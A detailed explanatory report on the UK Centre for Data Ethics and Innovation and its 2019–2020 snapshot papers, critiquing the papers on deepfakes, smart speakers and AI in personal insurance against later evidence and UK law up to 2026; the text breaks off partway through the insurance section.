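# The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's snapshot papers on deepfakes, smart speakers, personal insurance and facial recognition

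## What the Centre was and how it made the snapshot papers

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was an advisory body that the UK government set up in 2018 to study how the country should govern data and artificial intelligence. It published four short briefings, called snapshot papers, on technologies that worried the public at the time. The papers on deepfakes, smart speakers and the use of AI in personal insurance appeared on 12 September 2019, and the paper on facial recognition appeared on 28 May 2020. The Centre wrote them for non-experts and included suggestions but no formal recommendations, so the government did not have to reply.

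The Centre lost its board in 2023 and its name in 2024, and it stopped being a separate team in January 2025. The snapshot papers date from its early years, when it was trying to become a more firmly established body than a committee and still expected to succeed.

### An adviser inside a department

The government announced the Centre in the Autumn Budget of 2017 (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021) and consulted on the plan the following June. In the consultation paper, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, ministers promised to seek a "statutory footing" for the new body as soon as possible, which they called critical to its independence and authority. A statutory footing is a basis in legislation, which could give a body a legal existence and powers of its own, such as the power to request information.

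They got more than 100 responses. Most respondents wanted the Centre to advise rather than regulate, and many thought legislation should wait until the Centre had tried out its functions. Ministers took that course. Under the terms in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), published by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the Centre began as an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair, Roger Taylor, answered to the Secretary of State and had to agree each year's work programme with him. The Centre's jobs were to analyse and anticipate risks and opportunities, set out best practice, and advise on where government should act.

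Labour's digital spokesman, Liam Byrne, welcomed the announcement but criticised the lack of a statutory basis for the Centre's independence, according to the UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. He also doubted that a body that only wrote voluntary codes and published best practice would stop hate speech or data breaches.

The Centre's independence came from its board, which was accountable for everything the Centre published. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the bishop Steven Croft, the doctor and peer Robert Winston and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller. In its *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019), the Centre said that it worked independently of government, but that it was not a separate legal entity and was funded by DCMS. Both statements were true, because the board could decide what went into a paper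 but the people who drafted it worked for the department. The arrangement became easier to see during the pandemic. In its *How is the CDEI supporting the response to COVID-19?* (2020), the Centre called itself "operationally independent" and, in the same paragraph, reported that it had lent some of its staff to short-staffed government teams.

The Centre was also small, with three staff in 2018 and a budget of £2.5 million in 2019/20. Board members were already asking in April 2019 whether its ambitions were realistic.

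### How the series began

The snapshots came from a team called Analyse and Anticipate, whose job was to watch new technologies and inform public debate about them. On 17 April 2019 the team showed the board a draft paper on deepfakes as an example of what it might produce. The team described snapshots as short briefings that would respond to immediate public concerns. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's minutes, the board liked the content and format, agreed to a series, and thought each paper should take around 8 minutes to read. The board told the staff to come back with topics.

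By September the papers had doubled in length. The Centre's launch announcement, *CDEI publishes its first series of three snapshot papers on ethical issues*, described each one as a 15 to 20 minute read. The Centre's minutes don't explain the increase, but board members' comments on the drafts may account for some of it, since they mostly asked for more. According to the June minutes, members wanted the insurance paper to explain why the Centre had taken up the subject and what it was adding, and wanted the smart speaker paper to rest on good evidence. According to the July minutes, they pointed to developments from the previous few weeks that the drafts had missed.

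At the April meeting the team also proposed "zoom-in" papers, each examining one issue over several months. The board approved two, one on data sharing and one on facial recognition. Earlier research on facial recognition had mostly dealt with policing, and the team wanted to look at other uses as well. By July the Centre was also planning a facial recognition snapshot as part of the first series, but it missed that series and came out eight months after the others.

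The Centre told readers that its independent board had chosen the topics because they were current ethical issues that caused some public concern. This was not quite accurate for deepfakes, since staff had drafted that paper before the board approved the series. For the other papers, staff proposed topics and the board decided. The Centre's strategy listed nine questions to guide such choices, including whether immediate action was needed, how worried the public was, and whether somebody else was already working on the issue. The last was how far the work fitted the priorities of DCMS and the wider government, which was reasonable for a government adviser to consider but awkward given the Centre's independence.

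### What went into a paper

The stated purpose of the snapshot papers was to separate fact from fiction, clarify what people did and did not yet know about a subject, and outline what government and industry might do about it soon. Each paper was to explain what the technology was and how it worked, describe its opportunities and risks, identify the ethical questions and end with suggestions.

The team read academic literature, white papers and policy documents, and consulted experts. The Centre mentioned no survey, experiment or public call for evidence when describing its method. A snapshot is therefore a summary of other people's knowledge at a particular date, and it is fair to judge it by whether the team found the right sources, read them correctly and was honest about the gaps.

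At the July 2019 meeting, board members asked whom the team was talking to and whether that included people on the front line of using the technologies. The team answered that it tried to speak to a broad range of people. That answer is vague, though the minutes may have shortened it.

The smart speaker draft lacked some important facts because the companies that made and sold the devices held them, and the Centre had no power to demand them. The board agreed in June that the paper should be clear about what was missing for this reason. Although the paper was an explainer for the general public, members added that it could also serve as an example of why the Centre needed powers to get information on opaque subjects, which would support the Centre's argument for a statute.

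### Suggestions and recommendations

On paper, the Centre's advice carried some weight. In 2018 DCMS promised that the government would answer the Centre's substantive recommendations within six months, and the Centre's strategy described the government as "bound to consider and respond publicly". The promise was made in a policy document rather than an Act, but it was public, so ministers would have suffered some political damage if they had ignored it.

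The promise covered recommendations, and the snapshots made no formal ones, so a minister could ignore them without breaking it. In its launch announcement, the Centre offered "suggestions" for steps that industry and government might take. It used the phrase "formal recommendations" in the same announcement for two other projects, its reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithmic decision-making.

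The two reviews, which the government commissioned in the 2018 Autumn Budget, took much more work. When the Centre published interim reports in July 2019, it explained that it had issued calls for evidence and had academics survey the existing research. For the targeting review it also worked with the polling company Ipsos MORI on public events, some of them with young people, people in financial difficulty and people with mental health problems. For the bias review it hired an AI firm, Faculty, to compare technical methods of detecting and reducing bias in algorithms. The targeting review came out in February 2020 and the bias review in November 2020, two years after the Budget. By comparison, the deepfakes paper went from a draft before the board to publication in five months.

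The snapshot format was designed for speed, and the board had agreed from the start that snapshots should be easier to digest than reviews. The drawback was a weaker response from ministers. In the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), Oliver Dowden described how the two reviews had informed policy on online safety, advertising and data, and attached an appendix on each review. He also praised the Centre's AI Barometer (a survey of risks and opportunities across several sectors) and its repository of uses of AI against Covid-19, but he did not mention the snapshots. Even the reviews may not have received the prompt response that the terms called for. If Dowden's letter was the government's response to the targeting review, it came seventeen months after the review was published.

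### Reception, and the winter papers that never appeared

The series as a whole attracted little attention. The day after the launch, techUK, the technology industry's trade association, published a notice, *CDEI publishes snapshot papers on ethical issues in AI* (2019), which summarised each paper in a short paragraph and offered no opinion on any of them. The Centre's board met in Edinburgh on publication day. Its discussion of legislation overran, so it postponed several other items. The minutes of the meeting do not mention the snapshots.

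The Centre did not draw attention to the snapshots later either. Its two-year review counted twelve published reports, which may include the snapshots, but none of the five it named was a snapshot. One likely reason is that the Centre had changed its view of its purpose. By 2021 it was arguing that the debate had moved from principles to practice, and it wanted credit for working with the health service, councils and the police, which a set of introductory briefings did little to support.

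The Centre had planned to write more snapshot papers than it did. Its first timetable, preserved in the Society for Computers and Law's notice *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes interim reports on online targeting*, had a summer series from July to September 2019 and a winter series from December to February. In late July the Centre postponed the starts to late August and January. At the September launch it promised three more papers for winter 2019/20, without naming their topics.

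None of the three appeared, and the Centre seems never to have announced that it had dropped them. The board discussed publication plans on 12 December 2019, and the minutes cover the targeting review, the AI Barometer and a report on data sharing but do not mention winter snapshots. Six weeks later, according to the January minutes, the team told the board that it would keep snapshots in its programme for 2020/21.

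After the pandemic began, the Centre's board agreed on 19 March 2020 not to publish major work for the time being, according to its minutes. By 27 April the only snapshot on the Centre's public list of forthcoming work was the overdue one on facial recognition. On 30 April, according to that day's minutes, the snapshot team reported that it had switched its programme to Covid-19 and would produce a repository, blog posts and forums. When the Centre published the facial recognition paper, it named only the three papers of 2019 as predecessors. The launch text survives in a repost by BAPCO, a public-safety communications association, titled *CDEI publishes briefing paper on facial recognition technology*.

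Covid-19 probably ended the series, but it cannot be the only cause, because the winter papers were already missing from the board's discussion in December 2019, three months before the board first discussed Covid-19. It seems more likely that the original delay arose because a small staff also had to finish a major review and the first AI Barometer.

### How the Centre ended

Throughout this period the board was pressing for the Centre to be put on a statutory footing. In April 2019 it hoped for a place in the coming Online Harms Bill. In July it discussed the question at length with an official from DCMS and concluded that sooner was better, and that in the meantime the Centre should demonstrate its impact to help make the case. The snapshots were among the first work the Centre had to show. According to the Centre's minutes, members discussed the balance between independence and closeness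 to government on 27 May 2020, the day before the facial recognition paper came out, and agreed that September to keep pursuing independence "in the medium term".

By November 2020 DCMS was reviewing the Centre's role with help from outside consultants. In a written statement on 10 September 2021, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (UK Parliament, 2021), the minister John Whittingdale said the government was not planning to put the Centre on a statutory footing "at this time" and would not require it to report to Parliament separately from its department. The Centre had published the snapshots as an advisory body awaiting independence, but its main role would now be to put the government's own data and AI policy into practice. Whittingdale appointed a new advisory board, which kept a few of the old members. The government never revived the statutory plan.

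The new board lasted two years. It closed on 9 September 2023, according to the notice at the top of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's archive of minutes. In a farewell post, *Championing responsible innovation* (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023), board member Marion Oswald wrote of the board's "disbanding" and looked forward to the Centre "retaining its distinct identity". On 6 February 2024, the Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The unit said the new name reflected its mission more accurately (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024).

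The unit lasted under that name for less than a year. On 22 January 2025, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that the department had divided the unit's work and staff three ways. Staff working on responsible AI in public services went to an enlarged Government Digital Service. Those working on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy) went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the researchers on public attitudes joined a team on digital inclusion. In 2026 the blog is still online but closed to new posts, and in *About the blog* the unit describes itself in the past tense.

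## The paper on deepfakes

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Deepfakes and Audiovisual Disinformation* (2019) argued that convincing deepfakes were still hard to make, that crude ones were already hurting people depicted in fake pornography, and that legislation alone could not contain the problem. Most of this was a fair reading of the evidence in September 2019. But the Centre muddled its explanation of how the technology works and left out fraud. Although the worst harm it had found was sexual, almost all of its advice was about disinformation.

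### Four kinds of deepfake

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in 2017 began posting pornographic videos with the performers' faces replaced by other people's, usually celebrities'. The Centre used the word more widely, for any visual or audio content manipulated with advanced software to change how a person, object or environment appears.

The paper described four types of deepfake. Face replacement, or face swapping, puts one person's face onto another person. Face re-enactment, or puppetry, keeps a person's own face but changes its expressions, so that a politician, for example, seems to say something he never said. Face generation produces the face of a person who does not exist. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes images and another classifies them as real or fake. Speech synthesis builds a model of someone's voice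 that can read out any text.

Each type had limits in 2019. Re-enactment worked only if the target kept fairly still and faced the camera. Replacement required a good understanding of how both people looked from several angles. Synthetic speech was still immature, so forgers needed an impressionist, whose voice was difficult to match to the footage.

The paper ends with six "myths". One is that deepfakes are mostly face swaps, which the Centre answered by pointing out that there are four types. This doesn't follow, since there could be four types and face swaps could still account for nearly all the videos. In 2019 they probably did. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, found that 96% of the deepfake videos online that summer were pornographic, and face swapping was the usual way of making those. (They worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake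 detection, so they had a commercial interest in the subject.)

### How a face swap works

The Centre took its account of how deepfakes are made from Alan Zucconi, a developer it had interviewed, who divided the process into extraction, training and creation. In extraction, the forger cuts videos of both people into frames and crops each frame to the face. The results are better if the two people have similar faces and heads.

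Training uses an autoencoder, a neural network with two parts. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a much smaller set of numbers, called the latent face, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from those numbers. Both people share one encoder but have different decoders. *Understanding the Technology Behind DeepFakes* (Zucconi, 2018) explains that training a separate autoencoder for each person would not work, because each would represent faces in its own way and the two would be incompatible.

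During training, pictures of the source and the target go through the same encoder, then through a separate decoder for each person. Because the encoder has to work for both people, it learns to represent what their faces have in common, such as expression and the angle of the head. Each decoder learns to add one person's features. To make the swap, the software runs a frame showing the target through the encoder and then through the source's decoder, which gives the source's face with the target's expression.

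The Centre described this the wrong way round. In its version, the software encodes a picture of the source, y, and rebuilds it with the target's decoder. According to Zucconi's account, this operation, T(E(y)), gives the target's face with the source's expression. The Centre then correctly described the result of a face swap, which its steps would not produce. It also wrote that the encoder decompresses the image, when the encoder compresses it. None of the Centre's conclusions depend on these mistakes. Still, explaining the technology was one of the paper's main purposes, and Zucconi's article had been online for eighteen months.

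In the last step, creation, the forger inserts the new faces into the video, matching the angle of the target's head in every frame. The Centre considered this the hardest part. According to Zucconi, it is also the only part that relies on hand-written code, which makes errors more likely.

### How worried the Centre was

The Centre was less alarmed than newspapers that had called deepfakes "where truth goes to die" and a threat to the world order. FakeApp, a popular program for face swaps, was easy to use but tended to produce poor footage. Zao, a Chinese app that put users' faces into famous film scenes, worked only with scenes its makers had prepared. Making a convincing fake took many steps, any of which could go wrong, and the Centre thought this might explain why no deepfake of a politician had gone viral.

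That was only true of deepfakes intended to deceive. A few months earlier, an art collective had released Spectre, a set of deepfakes of people including Donald Trump and Mark Zuckerberg, which Ajder and colleagues said had an immediate viral impact. The Centre is more careful in its summary, saying that nobody had yet seen a convincing deepfake of a politician that could distort public debate.

The Centre was more worried about pornography, where a fake could cause distress without being convincing. It gave the example of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist. Someone had put her face into a pornographic video, which people shared more than 40,000 times.

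The paper cited Deeptrace's estimate of 8,000 pornographic deepfakes on adult websites. This seems to be the company's count from December 2018, which Ajder and colleagues gave as 7,964 deepfake videos of all kinds. By July 2019 the count was 14,678, but the Centre could not have used that figure because Deeptrace published it later in September, after the paper came out.

The Centre could have said more about DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. It described the app as "now discontinued", which was true of the original website. But Ajder and colleagues found that people were sharing repackaged copies of the software, that two new services offered a supposedly improved version from $1 per photo, and that the creators had sold the business to an anonymous buyer in July. Tools like this later became one of the main concerns of UK law on deepfakes.

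The Centre also pointed out that some of the most effective fakes needed little or no AI. In May 2019 somebody slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi so that she sounded drunk. (The Centre called her a senator, but she was Speaker of the House of Representatives.) One copy got more than 2.2 million views on Facebook in 48 hours. Britain soon had a case of its own. The Conversation's *UK election 2019* (2019) discussed a doctored clip of the Labour politician Keir Starmer from that year's general election campaign.

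### Real footage dismissed as fake

The Centre was also concerned that deepfakes would give people an excuse to deny things they had done. If any video might be fake, a person caught on camera can claim the footage is false, and others then have to prove it is real. The Centre quoted Paul Lester, an expert on visual communication, who expected courts to stop accepting images as physical evidence.

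It presented all this as something that might happen, although it could have cited two cases that had already occurred. In Gabon, the government released a video of President Ali Bongo at New Year 2019, after he had been out of public view for months. He looked odd, and many people, including a Gabonese politician, called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited his appearance as proof that something was wrong with him. In Malaysia, a minister and his supporters dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake. Ajder and colleagues reported that experts examined both videos and found no sign of manipulation. These cases support the Centre's argument better than its hypothetical ones, and suggest that people did not need to see a good deepfake before they started doubting real footage.

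### Law, detection and education

The Centre considered three remedies and found problems with each. Critics of legislation told the Centre that makers of deepfakes were hard to identify and often lived abroad. New laws might also restrict harmless uses, such as recreating dead actors for film sequels or copying the voices of patients with motor neurone disease before they lose their speech. Governments could also abuse such laws, and the Centre cited a new law in Singapore that Human Rights Watch had called a disaster for free expression online.

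The paper did identify a role for two kinds of law. One was the duty of care that ministers had proposed in the Online Harms White Paper, which would hold platforms responsible for dealing with harmful content. The other was an update to the law on sharing sexual images without consent, which the government had just sent for review.

The Centre reported that investigators could look for people who did not blink, or for sound that did not fit the room, but that views differed on the future of detection. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, worried that forgers would adapt each time a new method became public. Others expected AI-based detectors to keep improving. In *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues (2021) later reported that even simple changes in how people make deepfakes could drastically reduce a detector's reliability, which gives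 Farid's view some support. They added that platforms' video compression can remove the traces detectors rely on.

An alternative is to check where a video came from. The US company Truepic sold software that attached a digital fingerprint to an image when someone took it, so that others could later compare a copy with the original. The Centre noted that this might only work if nearly every phone and laptop had the software, and that it could expose people who need to stay anonymous, such as persecuted minorities. Even perfect detection would not settle which videos platforms should remove. Facebook, for example, had left the Pelosi clip up because it broke no rule.

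The Centre had the least evidence on education. It advised teaching people methods that would not go out of date, but admitted that nobody knew whether lessons helped people spot fakes in everyday life. It also called the idea that people would get used to deepfakes, as they had to Photoshop, "an assumption, not a fact".

Its practical suggestions were modest. DCMS might include deepfakes in its work on disinformation and keep talking to experts. Research councils could fund studies of how deepfakes affect people and new detection methods. News organisations might buy detection tools, platforms could share training data, and the public should be cautious about unfamiliar sources. These suggestions would have done little for somebody like Ayyub. The Centre had found that viewers of pornographic deepfakes mostly knew they were fake, so detection and media literacy could not remove the harm.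 Such victims needed a way to get the videos taken down and the makers punished, and on that the Centre offered only its support for the two legal reforms.

### Reception

The paper seems to have attracted little attention. In October 2019 the Information Literacy blog's *Deepfakes explained* (2019) recommended it as a useful overview. The European Science-Media Hub's *Deepfakes, shallowfakes and speech synthesis* (2019) mentioned the new deepfake laws in Texas and California and cited the paper for the view that legislation would not be enough.

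Ministers did not cite the paper when members of Parliament asked about deepfakes. In *Campaigns*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office on deepfakes in political campaigning, Smith (2019) referred to the Online Harms White Paper and a programme to protect elections. In *Video Recordings*, Barran (2020) replied for DCMS in similar terms to a question about banning deceptive deepfakes. Both treated deepfakes as part of the government's work on disinformation, as the Centre had suggested, but they may well have been doing so already.

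The paper received its warmest praise in an opinion article, *Deepfakes and their growing threat to truth*, published around the time of the 2021 Queen's Speech. The writer, who had helped draft an early bill on online harms, called the paper the government's only serious attempt to understand deepfakes and complained that it had been "lost in the noise".

### The Centre's list of developments to watch

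The Centre limited its judgement to the near term and listed five developments that could change it: techniques that need less data or computing power, cheap consumer software, better speech synthesis, progress in detection research, and more spending by platforms on detection.

The first two have clearly happened. In 2019, one service that Ajder and colleagues examined required 250 photos of the victim and two days of processing. The Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* describes AI models that produce pornography from a text prompt or an ordinary picture. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had already concluded in *Deepfake Defences* (2024) that anyone with modest technical skill could now make deepfakes much more easily. This overturned the Centre's claim, made in answer to another of its myths, that high-quality fakes still required considerable expertise.

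The abuse has also grown, including AI-generated child sexual abuse images, which the Centre did not discuss. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online, identified more of these images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). Better searching could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

Speech synthesis has improved as the Centre expected. By 2021, van Huijstee and colleagues had found that easily accessible applications were lowering the barriers to voice cloning. But the Centre's paper discussed synthetic speech as a soundtrack for fake videos and did not mention fraud, although the BBC had reported in July 2019 on thieves using fake voices to steal from companies. In one alleged case, a caller imitating a German chief executive persuaded the head of a British energy firm to send $243,000 to Hungary. Nobody has released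 a recording, so the voice may not have been synthetic, but the risk was already public. Ofcom now sorts harmful deepfakes into those that demean, defraud and disinform.

Detection is harder to assess, partly because the Centre chose to monitor research papers and spending rather than whether detectors worked. In December 2025 a minister was still describing work to explore ways of telling real from AI-generated media (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*), which suggests that the problem remained unsolved.

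Deepfakes of British politicians did eventually appear, and Smart Thinking's *Facing Fakes* describes several from the 2024 general election, including one in which Wes Streeting seemed to call his Labour colleague Diane Abbott a "silly woman". But the Centre was right to doubt the more dramatic predictions. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026), from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, found that reality was more complicated than many experts had expected, and that political uses of synthetic media went well beyond disinformation.

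### Whether legislation was a quick solution

The Centre also listed as a myth the idea that new legislation would be a quick solution, and it was right that changing the law would be slow. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, took on the review of intimate images in 2019 and gave its final advice in July 2022. It recommended making it a crime to share deepfake or "nudified" images without consent, but advised against criminalising simply making them.

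Parliament created the sharing offence through the Online Safety Act 2023, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains. The minister Sarah Sackman (2025) said in January that the government would also criminalise creation. It did so in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, six years after the review began.

Bailie (2026) explains in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, that in England and Wales it is an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Only magistrates' courts can try the offence, whereas in South Korea a person who creates a sexual deepfake can get up to seven years in prison. In August 2026 Scotland and Northern Ireland were still preparing their own offences for creating such images.

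This law applies only to intimate images made without consent. It therefore avoids one objection the Centre reported, that legislation could threaten film studios and people who need an artificial voice. The Centre had mostly been considering much broader proposals, such as a New York bill that treated a person's likeness as property.

Later events have given more support to the objection about identifying offenders. According to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), police investigating intimate images made with Grok, the AI model available on the social network X, have had to stop work on several cases because they could not identify suspects, get information from X or pursue people overseas.

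Parliament has also targeted the people who provide the tools. In October 2026 the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* gave police guidance on new offences covering nudification tools. Suppliers may be easier to find than users, since they have to attract customers, but those based abroad will still be hard to prosecute.

The duty of care that the Centre supported is now also law, but it covers less than the Centre had hoped. In 2019 ministers proposed that the duty cover disinformation. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with AI-generated content where it is illegal or harmful to children, according to a written answer published by UK Parliament (2025). A misleading clip of a politician that breaks no law therefore falls outside these duties. The offences on intimate images protect MPs like anyone else, so the Labour MP Emily Darlington went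 too far when she told PoliticsHome that MPs had "no protection" against deepfakes of themselves.

Platforms face increasing pressure over illegal content. In November 2026 Ofcom proposed tougher rules on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). On 2 December the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) announced that ministers were considering what further action to take.

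## The papers on smart speakers and personal insurance

The other two papers of September 2019 were about companies that learn about people from everyday data. A smart speaker picks up what somebody asks for at home, and an insurer may set a price by looking at how a customer drives or shops. The Centre thought that both could benefit customers, but that customers often had little idea what data companies collected. It had less evidence on smart speakers than on insurance, so in discussing them it often had to write about what companies might be doing.

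### How a spoken command travels

According to the Centre's *Smart Speakers and Voice Assistants* (2019), at least one in five UK homes had a smart speaker. The main voice assistants were Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant, Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana, which all worked in much the same way.

Suppose somebody says "Alexa, play some jazz". The smart speaker always holds the last few seconds of sound in a buffer, which it scans for the wake-word, "Alexa". When it detects the word, it starts streaming audio to the company's servers. Software there turns the speech into text, and the text into a request that a machine can act on. A program called a dialogue manager then selects a response, using what the user probably wants and details such as the speaker's location. It also selects the app to play the music. The servers send back the music and a spoken reply.

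The Centre rejected the popular belief that smart speakers are "always listening". It was right that the major assistants did not send everything said in a house to the cloud, which was what worried people most. But the microphone has to stay on to hear the wake-word, and the device sometimes mistakes another sound for it. The Centre called the resulting recordings "false accepts". Some users had found snippets of private conversation stored in their accounts. In one apparently rare case, a device mistook a conversation for a series of commands and sent a recording of it to the user's manager.

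The Centre expected false accepts to become less common, but gave no figure for how often they happened. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the company's servers check for the wake-word again, using more computing power, and end the stream if they don't find it. This can cut an accidental recording short but can't prevent it, because the audio has to leave the house to be checked.

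People also listened to some of the recordings. Amazon admitted in April 2019 that its reviewers used a sample to improve speech recognition. Google confirmed in July that contractors could listen to its recordings, after somebody leaked a batch from the Netherlands. Workers complained that they had no guidance on what to do when they heard something distressing. The Centre described the analysed material as anonymised, although it had just cited reports that some of the leaked recordings could identify users. By September, Google and Apple had suspended human review in Europe and Amazon had let users opt out. Amazon still has people review what it calls an extremely small sample of requests, but users can turn this off.

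### Profiling and single answers

The Centre's second concern was that companies might analyse how people speak as well as what they say. Tone of voice can reveal mood, tiredness or illness. Amazon had patented a version of Alexa that could detect illness from a user's speech and offer to sell her medicine. In its summary, the Centre warned that platforms might analyse sentiment or even aspects of mental health, and called the extent of this "opaque". The Centre said only in a footnote that, as far as it knew, no commercially available platform analysed sentiment in voice recordings, so anyone who read just the summary would have been more worried than the evidence justified.

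Companies could already learn a lot from the requests themselves, such as what music a household plays and when its alarms go off. The Centre wrote that voice assistants did not carry advertising but that their data could inform adverts elsewhere, though it also reported that Pandora Media was selling commercial time in streams that played only on smart speakers. This more ordinary kind of profiling is now well established. According to Washington University's *How Alexa is listening*, Amazon and other companies have typically used voice commands to personalise advertising.

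The Centre could not establish whether deleting a recording also deleted what a company had worked out from it. Amazon's FAQ gives a partial answer. The company deletes the recording and its transcript, but may keep other records, including what Alexa did in response. If a user chooses not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days.

The third concern was that a few companies would become gateways to news and shopping. Someone searching on a screen can look down a list of results, but a speaker will probably read out only the first, so the company that ranks them has more influence. Half of users said they got current affairs from their device, yet research found that fewer than a quarter could remember which brand produced their daily update. The Centre admitted that this concern was speculative. It quoted a technology consultant, Rob Blackie, who pointed out that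 people mainly used the devices for music, alarms and questions.

The Centre also thought that a company's choice of default could be helpful. In July 2019 the government and Amazon had announced that Alexa would answer health questions using the NHS website. Critics worried that the arrangement threatened privacy and favoured Amazon. The Centre defended it. The arrangement involved no patient data or payment, and other companies were free to use the same material.

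One of the Centre's more speculative worries was that children and vulnerable people might form relationships with voice assistants and follow their instructions too readily. This worry has become more pressing since 2019, when the assistants could not talk intelligently about politics or personal health. MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Arrives in the UK, Free During Early Access* (2026) describes a new version of Alexa that answers questions much as other chatbots do.

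### Advice on smart speakers, and later events

The Centre advised companies to explain clearly what they collected, where they stored it and whether people might listen to it. It also advised them to give users more control over what they shared, including with contractors and app developers, and suggested that they could process more speech on the device. It wanted regulators to gather evidence on how the technology affected privacy and choice. It told users to ask their assistants what happened to their data, and to change their settings or their device if they didn't like the answer. The advice to ask the assistant was weak, because the answer would come from the company whose conduct was in question.

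Board members had thought the paper could help make the case for powers to obtain information, but the published version never asks for them, although it criticises opacity several times. It lists six experts, including one from Google but none from Amazon, Apple or Microsoft.

Later research suggests that extra controls alone would not have achieved much. Ofcom's *Smart speakers research with the public* (2022) drew on a three-week online forum with 100 users and a trial in which 15 people who had never owned a speaker were sent one. Participants worried most about privacy and data use, but very few had changed the default settings. Those who took precautions were more likely to switch the speaker off or avoid private conversations near it. The sample was not representative, but if most people behave like this, default settings matter more than optional controls. The findings on news were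 more reassuring, as most of those who used a speaker for headlines treated it as an addition to fuller coverage elsewhere.

Processing speech on the device has not spread as the Centre hoped. In 2019 Google had just shrunk its speech models enough to fit on a speaker, and the Centre said it remained to be seen whether companies would then collect less data. Amazon later offered a setting that kept voice recordings out of its cloud, but withdrew it on 28 March 2025, saying that its new generative AI features relied on cloud processing. As SecurityWeek reported in *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, the setting had worked on only three devices, in English and in the United States, and fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. British users therefore never had the option. AIhub's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* (2025) explains that on-device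 processing has improved a lot but is still less accurate than cloud processing.

Parliament has dealt with one part of the gateway problem, live radio. According to the government's *Consultation on the designation of Radio Selection Services* (2026), voice-assisted devices now account for 18% of all radio listening. Under the Media Act 2024, ministers can designate any assistant that a significant number of people use to hear radio stations online. A designated assistant must play the station a listener asks for, through the station's preferred stream. It can't charge the station for this, or add advertisements without the station's agreement.

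Ofcom set the threshold at 700,000 UK users. Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri all passed it, and together they account for about 95% of the people who listen to online radio in this way. RadioToday's *Alexa and Siri face new rules to protect UK radio* (2026) reported that the media minister, Ian Murray, confirmed all three designations on 12 November and that the protections begin in April 2027. The protections also cover AI versions of the assistants, such as Alexa+.

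The Centre wanted regulators to watch for this sort of problem, although the government's consultation does not mention the Centre's paper. The rules don't affect which shop or news source an assistant chooses. TechRadar's *How to get early access to Alexa+ in the UK* lists the BBC and the Guardian among the news sources connected to the British version, so a listener who asks for the news without naming a source still depends on Amazon's choices.

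### What insurers expected from AI

The Centre's *AI and Personal Insurance* (2019) examined how personal insurance might change as machine learning let insurers use more data. The Centre expected AI to affect how they found customers, set prices, handled claims and advised people on avoiding risks. The British company Tractable already had software that estimated repair costs from photographs of a crashed car, and the American company Cape Analytics was assessing the condition of roofs from aerial images.

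In a poll by the consultancy PwC, 80% of insurance chiefs around the world said AI was already part of their business or would be within three years. A 2018 survey by another consultancy, Capgemini, found that only 2% of insurers had put AI into full-scale use, while 34% were still at the ideas stage and 13% were testing particular uses. The Centre sensibly concluded that adoption was at an early stage. Insurers had old computer systems, struggled to hire technical staff, and had to work with brokers and price comparison sites that had their own systems.

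### Data that customers did not knowingly hand over

The Centre divided the data that insurers use into three types. A life insurer that wants to know whether an applicant exercises can ask her on the application form (provided data), monitor her through a fitness tracker (observed data), or guess from the shopping recorded on her supermarket loyalty card (inferred data).

The objection to observed and inferred data was that insurers could collect them without a customer's knowledge. Few people filling in an online form would expect an insurer to collect data on how they moved the mouse. Insurers also bought data from other companies. Under a scheme called Ask It Never, Aviva asked customers fewer questions and found the answers elsewhere. This was convenient, but customers might think Aviva knew little about them, and they couldn't correct errors in records they didn't know about. The Centre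 blurred its own distinction by treating credit scores as provided data, even though insurers get them from somebody else.

Insurers replied that more data made their prices more accurate and helped them catch fraud. A claimant's social media posts, for example, might show that she was somewhere else at the time of an accident. Insurers did not always need consent, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to process personal data on other legal grounds. The public did not necessarily find these arguments persuasive. In 2016 Admiral attracted heavy criticism when it tried to use Facebook posts to predict how well people drove.

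### Pricing each customer separately

One insurer reportedly used 1,000 data points to judge a driver's risk, including whether the driver drank bottled or tap water. Critics feared that such detailed assessments would make some people uninsurable. The Centre thought insurers were unlikely to refuse these people outright, but might quote them prices they could not afford.

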